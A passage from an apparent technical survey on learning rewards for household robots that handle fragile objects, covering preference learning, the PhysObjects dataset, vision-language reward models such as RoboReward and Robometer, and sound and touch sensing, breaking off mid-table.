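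This loop has an advantage similar to that of VICE. When the agent finds a strange behaviour that the network overrates, a person may see clips of it and reject them. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, explains that Christiano and colleagues avoided wasting questions by training several networks and asking about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. If three networks give one clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three say 80%, the answer will probably teach them little.

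The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip. According to Singh and colleagues, the simulated experiments took about a thousand human comparisons and tens of millions of steps of practice, while their own robot took tens of thousands of steps. They add that clips can be hard to compare early in training, when all of them are equally bad. The people watched videos, but the reward network in these experiments took simple state variables as input, not images. The backflip is therefore good evidence that people can teach a movement they couldn't easily write a reward for, but not that a network can learn the same thing from camera images.

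Adding up separate rewards for each moment also limits what the network can learn. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 human answers to teach the same simulated robot to flip twice in one jump. A reward based on each moment alone failed, because the robot's position in mid-air doesn't show whether it is on its first or second rotation. The successful network also used the earlier part of the movement, much as a reward machine keeps track of which items are already in the sink.

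### Learning from a narrated video

People often explain what they are doing while they do it, and Tung, Harley and colleagues used such narration as training data in *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (2018). Demonstrators wore a camera and a microphone on their heads and said things like "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle" as they moved objects. Speech recognition transcribed the words and matched them to the video.

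For a sentence such as "the orange is in the bowl", an object detector draws one box around the orange and another around the bowl in each frame. A small network takes the sentence and the positions and sizes of the two boxes, and outputs a score for how well they match. Training teaches the network to score the last few frames of the demonstration higher than the first few. The same orange and bowl appear in both sets of frames, so the network can't tell the sets apart just by recognising the objects and has to learn what changed.

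Before this training, the network had learned only from a large set of labelled photographs, and it judged four relations ("in", "behind", "left" and "right") correctly 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on 14 videos, it reached 92%. When the negative examples were randomly chosen photographs, accuracy was 50%, so the improvement seems to have come from the matched before-and-after frames.

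Tung and colleagues then used the learned detector to train a simulated arm to put objects into containers. A policy that used the positions of the objects' boxes succeeded 88% of the time with familiar objects and 50% with new ones. With perfectly accurate rewards, it reached 96% and 78%. Although the detector was 95% accurate on a balanced test for this task, success on new objects was 28 percentage points lower with its rewards than with perfect ones. A second policy, which used whole images, did worse overall but did no worse with the learned reward than with the perfect one.

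The before-and-after method suits properties that an action changes. A video of a glass falling off a table could be used to teach "broken", but it is less suited to teaching "fragile", because the glass is just as fragile in the first frame as it is just before it lands.

### Predicting progress with a pretrained network

Much recent work trains progress rewards on videos of successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are better. The training data therefore contains few failures. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers have tried to make up for this. ReWiND (2025), which did worse than FLORA's reward program on the box-opening task, also trains on videos played backwards, which show progress being undone. Robometer (2026) adds separate training to rank expert demonstrations above failed or poor attempts. RoboReward (2026) uses a vision-language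 model to write other instructions for existing videos, which turns them into examples of unfinished tasks.

Krack and colleagues instead train a network on both good and bad behaviour in a simulator. The simulator already computes a detailed reward from privileged information, and the network learns to predict that reward from camera images. They collected 770 recordings of robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons. The recordings include random movements and expert policies that start moving randomly after finishing a task, so that the network also trains on finished tasks being undone.

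The reward network takes a written goal and two images, one from a camera on the gripper. DINOv3, a vision network with 21 million parameters, divides each image into a grid of patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. Krack and colleagues leave DINOv3 unchanged and train only a small network on top of it. That network compresses each patch to four numbers but keeps the grid, which preserves information about where things are. The written goal rescales and shifts the values inside the small network, so the same image can score high for "open the door" and low for "close the door".

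The network trains on pairs of moments from the same task, using the simulator's reward to determine which is better. The loss is essentially Bradley-Terry, with the simulator in place of a person. The network therefore learns the order of situations rather than exact rewards, and human comparisons could replace the simulator's. This matters for a concept like fragility because the simulator has no reward for it.

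On new recordings of the training tasks, the network put more than 80% of pairs in the right order when their true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. It did worse on larger differences, which Krack and colleagues attribute to the fact that two nearly identical images can have very different rewards, for example just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. The network also ranked moments within random attempts much less accurately than moments within expert ones. This is a problem for training from scratch, because a new policy starts out moving randomly.

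The evidence that the reward works on new tasks is weak. The researchers trained the network on tasks that included opening a drawer, then tested it on closing one. It put 51% of pairs in the right order, no better than guessing, compared with 93% on the training tasks. They attribute this to the simulator's reward for closing the drawer, which is mostly all-or-nothing and so barely reflects progress. That is plausible, since the network did much better on expert attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. On a real robot, they had no true reward for comparison and could only check that the predicted one looked sensible.

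They also trained policies on eight of the simulated tasks. As in FLORA, the reward at each step was the change in the network's score plus a reward for success. Most of the tasks were solved with this reward or the simulator's own detailed one, but not with the success signal alone. No reward solved the assembly task. The predicted reward is therefore useful, but the success signal still came from the simulator, and the policies were given the objects' positions by the simulator instead of images.

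### When the picture hides something

Suppose the glass is in the sink, hidden from the camera by the pan in front of it. The image is the same whether the glass is whole or broken, so a network whose only input is this image has to give both situations the same reward. If the robot pushes the pan backwards and crushes the glass, the reward may be 0.9 both before and after, so the robot gets no penalty for breaking it.

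Krack and colleagues point out that this also breaks the guarantee that adding changes in potential to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The 1999 proof of that guarantee assumes that the potential depends on the true state of the world, but an image shows only part of that state. In their simulated tasks, two cameras usually showed the whole scene, so the problem was mostly theoretical. In a full sink, though, some items nearly always hide others.

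More cameras would help when a pan hides a glass, but a hot pan can still look exactly like a cold one. Krack and colleagues suggest giving the reward network a memory or letting it see the whole recording. The network could then treat a pan as hot if it saw the pan come off the stove a minute ago, and could allow for a glass being behind the pan if it saw the glass go into the sink. But the recording won't show the glass breaking if that happens out of view of every camera.

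## Can fragility be learned from photographs?

A network that learns fragility from pictures needs judgements about many different objects. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces PhysObjects, a dataset of such judgements for photographs of household objects. It covers fragility and nine other physical concepts. The team used it to train a vision-language model that a robot can query about the objects in front of it.

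### Collecting the judgements

The photographs came from EgoObjects, a public collection of frames from first-person household videos. It contains 4,203 individual objects in 277 categories. Gao and colleagues split the data by object, so every object in the test was new to the model.

Workers on a crowdsourcing site compared the fragility of two objects, each marked with a green box in its own photograph. They chose the left object, the right object, "equal" or "unclear". The instructions defined fragility as how easily an object can be broken or damaged, and told workers to call an object more fragile if they would handle it more carefully to avoid breaking it. Gao and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of ratings because few people could say, for example, how deformable a sponge is out of 10.

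Three workers judged each example. Across all ten concepts, 573 workers gave 39,600 annotations. A fifth of the sampled pairs showed two objects from the same category, such as two mugs, so knowing the category wasn't always enough. A tenth of the questions had known answers, and the researchers dropped the data of anyone who got fewer than 80% of those right.

Simple rules about categories produced another 417,000 annotations. For fragility, the rule was that every water glass and every television is more fragile than any key, dumbbell, screwdriver or kitchen knife. This rule covers so few categories that it produced only 2,587 annotations, while about three quarters of the 417,000 concern deformability. Fragility training therefore used about 2,100 pairs from workers and 2,400 from the rule.

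At least two of the three workers gave the same answer for 93.6% of the fragility pairs, and all three agreed on 53.1%. Three people picking at random from "left", "right" and "equal" would produce a majority 78% of the time but would all agree only 11% of the time, so the 53.1% is better evidence that people share a concept of fragility. Still, the workers were not unanimous on almost half the pairs.

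### Turning a yes-or-no question into a score

Gao and colleagues started with InstructBLIP, an existing vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. They gave it a picture of one object, asked "Is this object fragile?" and computed a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

s = p(yes) / p(no)

The predicted probability that a person would call object 1 more fragile than object 2 is

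P(1 over 2) = s1 / (s1 + s2)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with s as the object's strength and its natural logarithm as the score u.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 for a water glass, and the reverse for a key. The glass scores 4 and the key scores 0.25, so the glass should win 4/4.25, or about 94%, of comparisons. If a worker picked the glass, the training penalty is −ln 0.94, or about 0.06. If the worker picked the key, the penalty is about 2.83, and training changes the scores a lot. If the worker answered "equal", the penalty is the average of the two, about 1.45, and training moves the scores closer together.

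### How accurate was it?

The test used only pairs for which at least two workers agreed that one particular object was more fragile.

| Method | Correct on fragility |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the training data | 64.9% |
| A language model that got only the objects' category names | 64.9% |
| InstructBLIP before tuning | 78.4% |
| InstructBLIP after tuning | 94.6% |
| InstructBLIP after tuning, with a reworded question | 83.8% |

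The first row means little, because it depends on how often the more fragile object was on the left. Gao and colleagues point out that random guessing, at 50%, is a more natural baseline. The second row is more useful, because that language model had the correct category names and 128 examples and still did much worse than the tuned model. This suggests that the pictures contain information about fragility that the category names don't, though a more recent language model might extract more from the names.

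The tuned model's accuracy on fragility fell from 94.6% to 83.8% when the question was reworded as "Is this object easily breakable?", which means almost the same thing to a person. The test was small, however. It had 57 fragility pairs before the researchers removed ties and disagreements, and the percentages in the table fit about 37 scored pairs. If so, the model got 35 right with the original question and 31 with the new one. The 95% confidence interval for 35 out of 37 runs from about 82% to 99%, so part of the drop could be chance. The average accuracy over all eight concepts used in training is more reliable. Tuning raised it from 66.2% to 87.5%, and the tuned model reached 84.1% with reworded questions.

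The tuned model, at 94.6%, probably predicts the majority's view about as well as a single worker does. The agreement figures imply that when there was a majority, the average worker sided with it about 86% of the time. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the 86% includes pairs that the majority called equal.

Tuning also helped with two concepts that Gao and colleagues had left out of the training data. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.3% on density and from 65.4% to 73.0% on how much liquid a container can hold, with up to 500 test pairs for each. Both concepts are closely related to ones in the training data, such as mass, so this is only modest evidence that the model could handle an unrelated concept. Tuning also slightly reduced accuracy on a standard test of general questions about images, from 71.4% to 67.5%.

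### Using the answers in a robot's plans

Gao and colleagues then connected the tuned model to a planner. An object detector lists the objects in a scene, and the language model GPT-4 receives the list with an instruction such as "Bring me the most fragile object." GPT-4 generates questions about the objects, and the tuned model outputs the most likely answers to each question with their probabilities. GPT-4 then generates a plan from a fixed set of actions, such as picking up an object or bringing it to a person.

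A person outside the research team judged the plans for 51 tasks in eight real scenes. GPT-4 got 33.3% right without a vision-language model, 56.9% with the original InstructBLIP and 88.2% with the tuned version. The improvement was largest for tasks that combined several concepts, such as finding a metal container that can hold water.

On a real robot arm, plans succeeded in four of ten tasks with the original model and nine of ten with the tuned one. The researchers made sure that every movement worked, so these results reflect only whether the plan chose the right objects and actions. One task was to move the most fragile object to the side. The robot could pass by choosing the right object, so the test didn't measure whether it would handle a wine glass more gently than a pan.

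### Do newer models already know this?

InstructBLIP dates from 2023, and later general-purpose models might judge fragility well without special training. The closest evidence comes from *Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark covers 17 physical properties, including fragility. One type of question asks which of several marked objects has a given property. On real photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81.0% of these correctly and GPT-5 78.4%. On computer-generated scenes, their scores were 50.4% and 42.3%.

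On the real photographs, but not on the computer-generated scenes, both models did worse when they had to work out which property mattered. A typical question of this kind asks which object could serve as a temporary stepstool. On those that depended on physical properties, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.8% and GPT-5 scored 60.5%. Asked in one example which object water would damage, GPT-5 relied on how close the objects were to the sink instead of what they were made of. A robot could similarly protect the object nearest the edge of the table instead of the most fragile one.

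These percentages cover many properties, so the figure for fragility alone could be higher or lower. The benchmark also assigns properties to types of object, so it can test whether a model knows that wine glasses are fragile, but not whether it can tell a delicate wine glass from a tough one. Gemini wrote the object descriptions that people used to develop the labels, which may have given Gemini 2.5 Pro a slight advantage.

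Models score much lower on other benchmarks. *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models on four-option questions about the physical world. On object properties such as mass, stiffness and elasticity, GPT-4o scored 56.9% and people scored 97.1%. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2025) asked models to count the objects with a given property, such as "breakable", and the best model got fewer than 40% of the counts right.

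Part of the difference comes from the questions. Before tuning, InstructBLIP scored 78.4% on the fragility pairs, where guessing gives 50%, but only 41.1% on PhysBench's property questions, where guessing gives 25%. PhysBench often requires a model to compare several images or follow a video. When a question asks for a count, missing one object makes the answer wrong, even if the model judges breakability correctly. "Breakable" is also a weaker property than "fragile".

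A low score can also reflect the design of the test rather than poor knowledge of physics. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) lists fragility as something a robot should assess before acting, but doesn't include it among the 12 properties it tests. The nearest is hardness, for which the best model scored 43.9% on web photographs and 64.2% on pictures from a humanoid robot's surroundings. However, no model scored above 36.2% on the colour of objects in the web photographs, and one scored 0%. Models that can describe a photograph in detail can usually recognise colours. The answer format or the choice of labels probably caused some of the errors, so we shouldn't put much weight on the hardness figures.

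A more serious concern is that a model may answer from text about typical objects instead of from the picture. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 models on whether physical quantities stay the same when a scene changes. The models performed near chance. They tended strongly to answer that nothing had changed, and on balanced tests they did worse with the images than without them. The study didn't test fragility, where the same habit would be hard to notice, because a model that has learned from text that glasses break easily will be right about most glasses without using the details of any picture. *PhysVista* (2026), which tested models on real and AI-generated videos, likewise concludes that modern models recognise what is in a scene well but still have an incomplete grasp of its physics.

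### Looking fragile and being fragile

The fragility labels in PhysObjects come from people who looked at photographs, and nobody broke the objects to check. The 94.6% measures how often the tuned model agrees with those people, who can be wrong. Suppose the owner has an acrylic wine glass that looks exactly like her crystal ones. Workers would call it fragile, and a model that correctly disagreed would lose a point. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct this, because every new worker would see the same misleading picture.

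Appearance is still decent evidence of fragility for most household objects, and some mistakes do little harm. If the robot treats an acrylic glass as crystal, it wastes a few seconds. The more serious mistakes involve fragile things that look sturdy, such as a hard drive in a metal case or a mug with a hairline crack. The tuned model receives each object as an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which may not show a thin crack.

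The instruction about careful handling adds another difference between the labels and physical fragility. A person might handle a borrowed camera more carefully than a cheap tumbler, even if the tumbler breaks more easily, because the camera costs more to replace. Workers who followed the instruction literally would call the camera more fragile. The resulting score mixes how likely an object is to break with how much someone would mind. The owner may be happy with this, since she wants the robot to take care of expensive things.

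A more precise question can remove some of the ambiguity. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) instructs annotators to judge whether a gripper's maximum force could irreversibly damage an object. This specifies the type and strength of the stress, at least for a given gripper. For the command "put carrot on plate", the example answer is that there is a risk of damage, because a real carrot can bruise or crack. The label describes a real carrot, and the annotator separately records any explicit sign that the object is a toy. This is a sensible way to handle missing information, but a rubber carrot with no such sign gets the same label as a real one.

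### From a score to a reward

Even if people always judged correctly, their comparisons would not show the point at which an object breaks. Multiplying every object's s by the same number leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged but can alter what the robot does.

Suppose s is 4 for the drinking glass and 0.43 for the plastic cup. The formula s/(1 + s) then gives fragility values of 0.80 and 0.30. The strain feature multiplies each value by the load on that item. The sink is crowded, so the robot has to rest the pan either partly on the glass, with a load of 0.5, or entirely on the cup, with a load of 1.

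| | Fragility of glass | Fragility of cup | Strain if the pan rests on the glass | Strain if the pan rests on the cup | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Cup |
| All scores multiplied by 4 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.63 | Glass |

Both sets of scores predict that 90% of people would call the glass more fragile, so the workers' comparisons can't show which set is right. But with the second set, the robot puts the pan on the glass. The carrying reward has the same problem. It penalises speed when the fragility value is above 0.5, so the robot can carry the cup at full speed with the first set but has to slow down with the second. InstructBLIP's original training probably keeps its "yes" and "no" answers roughly sensible, but the comparisons don't guarantee it.

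A designer can avoid this by fixing the scale directly. *Agentic RAG-VLM* (2026) describes a grasping system tested on 12 household objects, with fragility values from 0.0 for a wooden cube to 0.9 for a wine glass. In one task, the robot must approach cautiously to pick up a cup near a glass vase, which has a value of 0.8. Retraining a network doesn't change these values, but 0.9 is still not a force or a drop height. Someone has to decide how slowly the robot should move near an object with that value, and how much time the extra care is worth.

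Physical measurements would give the scale a meaning, and they can also improve predictions made from a photograph. *Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to predict, from one picture, the smallest force that will hold an object. When the model also received records of similar earlier grasps, its average error fell by 72%, to 0.43 newtons at best, which implies an error of about 1.5 newtons from the picture alone. In real-world tests on 30 new objects, the system chose an appropriate force 87% of the time, up from 63%.

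This is the force needed to hold an object, not the force that would break it. A safe grip force for the drinking glass must lie between the two. The robot can learn the lower limit by gripping too lightly and letting the glass slip a little, but finding the upper limit by experiment means breaking a glass. Packaging engineers likewise have to damage products to measure a damage boundary.

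## Can a general vision-language model supply the reward?

The model tuned on PhysObjects scores single objects, and code still has to turn those scores into a reward. A vision-language model might also score the robot's behaviour directly. The owner would type "put the glass in the sink", and the model would score how well the robot's camera images match that instruction. She wouldn't have to label anything, and the same model could supply the reward for every job in the house.

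### Matching an image to a sentence

The simplest method needs no training on robots at all. CLIP, a model trained on captioned photographs, turns an image and a sentence into embeddings of the same length, which are more alike when the sentence fits the image. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues and, separately, Baumli and colleagues used this kind of similarity as a reward:

r = cos(embedding of camera image, embedding of instruction)

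Suppose an image's similarity to "a glass in a sink" is 0.24 while the glass is on the table and 0.28 once it is in the sink. The reward rises by only 0.04, and a change in lighting might shift it as much. A designer can make the reward more sensitive by comparing two sentences. If the final image scores 0.28 for "a glass in a sink" and 0.25 for "a glass on a table", multiplying the gap by 100 and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first sentence a probability of 95%. Zhang and colleagues note that raw similarity scores often need such adjustment because they aren't calibrated measures of progress.

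Changing the sentence to "a glass placed gently in a sink" wouldn't make this reward sensitive to gentleness, because a picture of the glass in the sink doesn't show how the robot put it there.

### Letting the model compare images

RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces the person who compares video clips with a vision-language model. The model receives two images and the goal, and picks the image closer to the goal. A small reward network learns from many such choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot trains on that network's output.

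This saves a lot of time. If the large model needs one second per query and the robot practises for a million steps, using it to score every step would take more than 11 days. Using it for 5,000 comparisons would take about 83 minutes, and the small network could then score each step almost instantly.

The small network also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model tends to pick images in which the gripper hides a crack, training on more of its comparisons will only reinforce this mistake.

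### The probability of the word "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, get a score from a model without training anything. They give it the video so far, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task and a request to decide whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

r = ln P("True" given the video so far and the instruction)

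If this probability is 0.01 when the gripper reaches for the glass, 0.05 when it lifts the glass and 0.4 when the glass is in the sink, the rewards are −4.6, −3.0 and −0.9.

An earlier method, Generative Value Learning, shuffled a video's frames and asked the model to write a progress score for each one. It worked fairly well with Gemini but poorly with open models. Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers, and their results on 497 recordings of successful tasks support this. They measured how well the scores followed the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.32 with the older method and 0.94 with TOPReward. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different set of recordings, the older method did better, scoring 0.57 to TOPReward's 0.43. Chen and colleagues think this may be because Gemini's interface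 puts every prompt into a chat format, which also lowered open models' scores in their tests.

Small changes to the wording also matter. Scoring the probability of the instruction itself instead of "True" gave worse results. If the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" probably becomes likely as soon as an apple is visible, peeled or not.

The score depends on the instruction. For 150 successful videos, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with one from another task. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. So the model usually gave "True" a fairly low probability even when the robot had succeeded, and the reward is more useful for comparing videos than for estimating the chance of success.

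The robot test used imitation learning. For each of six tasks, Chen and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations and trained a policy to copy them, giving more weight to steps where the reward, r, rose. A step that raised r by 3 got a weight of 1.82, and one that lowered it by 3 got 0.55. Over ten trials of each task, the policy completed an average of 68% of the subtasks, compared with 48% for ordinary copying. That is a good result, but the policy did not learn by trial and error, so its training did not search for behaviour that the model overrated.

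### Training the model on robot videos

Other researchers tune a vision-language model on robot videos to estimate progress. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) present the two main systems from 2026, both built on Qwen3-VL. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, from 2025, instead estimate the change between two images.

| System | Training data | Output |
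|---|---|---|
| VLAC | About 300,000 recordings | Progress gained or lost between two images |
| Robo-Dopamine | About 100,000 recordings | The same, with images of the start and the goal for reference |
| RoboReward | 45,072 pairs of a video and a score | A score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt |
| Robometer | About 1.06 million recordings | Progress and success at each frame, and which of two videos is better |

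Estimating changes in progress suits reinforcement learning because the robot needs to know whether its last action helped. But calculating total progress means adding up the estimates, which also adds up their errors. If each of 20 estimates is 0.02 too high, the total is 0.4 too high.

To add failures to RoboReward's training data, Lee and colleagues cut some successful videos short and had language models write new instructions for others. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. The data also included real attempts that people had scored. The smaller version of RoboReward was off by an average of 0.85 points when trained with the invented failures and 1.45 points when trained without them. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

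The larger version had an average error of 0.67 on 2,831 test videos, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.81. This ranking probably overstates GPT-5 mini's accuracy, because it helped to write and check the invented failures. Its error was slightly higher than the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B's on the test videos that people had scored (0.86 against 0.85), but much lower on the others (0.68 against 0.89). The general models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

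Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with different rewards on two tasks that were new to it. The percentages are success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Google designed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for robotics, but it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When asked to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled the box, although the video didn't clearly show either.

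Robometer combines three training penalties, one each for errors in estimating progress, success and which of two videos is better. In a successful demonstration, the progress target is the share of the video that has passed, so frame 5 of 20 gets 0.25. Failed attempts usually have no progress target, so Robometer learns from them by comparing pairs of videos. It also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction and on videos that run partly backwards.

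Liang and colleagues used Robometer's reward to improve an existing policy on a real robot. Robometer also determined when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a single-step task and from 20% to 70% on a two-step task. When RoboReward supplied the reward instead, the success rates reached 55% and 20%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, and training then reinforced the mistake.

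### What the test scores mean

One of the most common tests of these models checks whether their rewards put the frames of a successful video in the right order. A reward that measured only the time since the video started would order every frame correctly, but it would give the same reward to a robot that puts the glass in the sink and one that waves its arm for the same length of time. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat frame order as a test of whether scores follow time, which is weaker than a test of whether they measure progress.

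Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer and tested them on new recordings from scenes that were not in the training data. The ranking score is 1 if the model puts every pair of attempts at the same task in the right order and −1 if it gets every pair wrong.

| Training | Frame order | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
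| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Ignoring ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%. The frame-order score hardly changed, so anyone looking only at that score would have missed almost all of the improvement.

Frame-order scores also vary a lot between research groups. Chen and colleagues reported 0.94 for TOPReward and 0.86 for Robometer, while Liang and colleagues reported 0.40 for TOPReward and 0.94 for Robometer. The groups used different recordings and slightly different formulas, but the formulas can't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues still got 0.92 for TOPReward with the other group's type of correlation. The prompt format may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues also tested Robo-Dopamine without the goal image it was designed to use, which probably lowered its score. Until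 an independent group tests all these systems under the same conditions, we shouldn't rely much on the rankings.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking that a model's scores match explicit labels of progress and change when the instruction changes. The scores should stay accurate when a robot fails, goes backwards or tries again. The model should also be able to signal uncertainty, for example when a pan hides the glass. A model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

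Training a robot is the most practical test of a reward, and accurate rewards seem to help. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a better policy doesn't prove the reward is faithful, because the result also depends on how the robot explores, how people reset the scene and what kind of policy it uses. Success rates also measure only the outcomes the researchers chose to count. If a robot learns to get all three items into the sink in 85% of attempts instead of 20%, the reward was useful, but the success rate doesn't show whether the robot puts the pan on top of the glass.

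### Cost and delay

A large model has to process several images and an instruction before it returns a score. Zhang and colleagues list this delay as one of the main obstacles to using such models while a robot works. How much the delay matters depends on how often the robot needs a score.

RoboReward gives one score per attempt. In the real-robot experiment, each run had 6,000 steps and each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so a run required at least 86 scores, and a delay of several seconds per score would have been tolerable. Robometer is designed to score every frame. Its single-step task took 10,000 steps and at most 45 minutes, which leaves at most about 0.27 seconds per step for both moving and scoring. If Robometer scored every step, a slow model would have made the experiment much longer. TOPReward runs the model separately for each point in the video that it scores.

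The process that created RoboReward's training labels is slower still, because it calls language models several times to analyse a video, write instructions and check the result. Lee and colleagues consider it too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so they ran it once and trained RoboReward to predict the labels in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and calling a large one only at important or uncertain moments. For the table, a large model could identify the fragile items once, before the robot starts, and ordinary code could then track their speed and load.

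### Does the reward depend on how the robot did it?

Under RoboReward's scoring guide, annotators judge only the final state. A robot that slams a glass into the sink without breaking it gets 5 out of 5 for "put the glass in the sink", just like one that lowers it carefully. Under this guide, the model would be wrong to deduct a point for the slam.

Robometer scores the whole course of a task, so it can detect some accidents. When a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high. Liang and colleagues also tested both on 100 recordings, 70 of them failures, half of which were irreversible, such as drops and spills. Robometer scored 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But dropping the marker set the task back, whereas dropping a glass into the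 sink when instructed to put it there moves it closer to the goal, so a progress reward may well increase.

Rough handling can also happen too fast for these models to detect. A glass falls 30 cm in about a quarter of a second. When Robometer compares two videos, it gets eight frames from each. In a 20-second video, evenly spaced frames are almost three seconds apart, so the chance that one of them shows the glass in the air is only about 9%. Even then, it would be hard to judge the glass's speed from that one frame. Zhang and colleagues warn that such coarse sampling can miss slight object motion, unstable grasping and early contact failure. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability, and may not recognise problems with them until they become visible.

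Progress targets based on time may even discourage care. Pausing to get a better grip on the glass is still progress, but it can look like a stall. Zhang and colleagues want future models to recognise slow but useful work, and they note that people can label things like acceptable contact, which are hard to infer from elapsed time.

With TOPReward, the owner could ask for gentleness explicitly by replacing the statement that the robot completed the task with one that it handled the glass gently. This would be easy to try, but Chen and colleagues tested only whether tasks were completed. *Task Success is not Enough* (2024) is more relevant because it investigates whether video-language models can act as critics that catch undesirable behaviour.

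None of the benchmarks from RoboReward, TOPReward and Robometer scores damage or careless handling separately, but benchmarks for policies do. *ManiPhysicsBench* checks whether the contact forces during a robot's attempt exceed the damage threshold for each grasp, because completing a task doesn't show that the object is intact. *OopsieVerse* (2026) measures damage in simulated household tasks, including grasping and shelving fragile objects. Most of its tasks can be done with a shortcut that risks damage or a safer, more careful method, like the quick and careful ways of clearing the table.

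These simulators could also test reward models. A researcher could record a rough and a careful attempt at each task, both successful, and count how often a reward model gives the careful one the higher reward. A model that scored only completion would get about half of the pairs right, and one that favoured speed would do worse.

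## What do sound and touch add?

A microphone can record a glass breaking even when a camera misses it because the impact is too quick or a pan is in the way. Touch can reveal how tightly a gripper is holding the glass. Glass hardly bends, so it looks the same whether the grip is light or about to crush it, but a soft fingertip on the gripper flattens more as the grip tightens.

### Turning sound and touch into numbers

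A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, producing a list of numbers called a waveform. At a common rate of 44,100 measurements per second, three seconds of sound give 132,300 numbers. A single measurement, like a single pixel, means very little, because the pressure rises and falls even in a steady tone.

Software therefore often converts the waveform into a spectrogram. It cuts the waveform into short windows of, for example, 1,024 measurements (23 milliseconds) and calculates how strong each frequency is in each window. The result is a picture with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. A ringing glass shows up as a few long horizontal lines, and a dull thud as a short smear at the low frequencies. A neural network can turn this picture into an embedding, as it does with a photograph. Some networks take the waveform directly.

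Touch can also be recorded as an image. The DIGIT sensor is a fingertip with a soft pad, lit from inside, and a small camera behind the pad. The camera photographs how the pad deforms against an object, over an area of 16 by 19 mm. Each pixel covers about 0.06 mm.

### A toy that squeaks

In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) used sound and touch to teach a robot hand to pick up a soft toy that makes a noise when squeezed too hard. The hand gripped with its thumb and middle finger, each with a DIGIT touch sensor at the tip.

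The robot collected its own training data. It took hold of the toy, recorded a camera image and two touch images, and then grasped again with a randomly chosen hand position and finger pose. A microphone on the hand recorded three seconds of sound during this second grasp. If the sound passed a set threshold, the grasp counted as rough, and otherwise as gentle. The robot then tried to lift the toy, and the grasp counted as stable if the toy stayed in the hand for four seconds. The robot made 1,500 grasps in 25 hours, with these results:

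| | Gentle | Rough |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 364 | 385 |
| Not stable | 609 | 142 |

Only 24% of the random grasps were both stable and gentle, and more than half of the stable ones were rough.

Nakahara and Calandra then trained a network to predict both results before the robot squeezes. The network takes the camera image, the touch images and a proposed grasp, and outputs the probability that the grasp will be stable and the probability that it will be gentle. Sound serves only to label the training data, much as the simulated stress in the tofu experiment was available only during training.

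To choose a grasp, the robot generates 100,000 candidates and discards those with a predicted gentleness of 0.95 or less. It picks the most stable of the rest. This rule differs from a weighted sum, as three invented candidates show:

| Grasp | Probability stable | Probability gentle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
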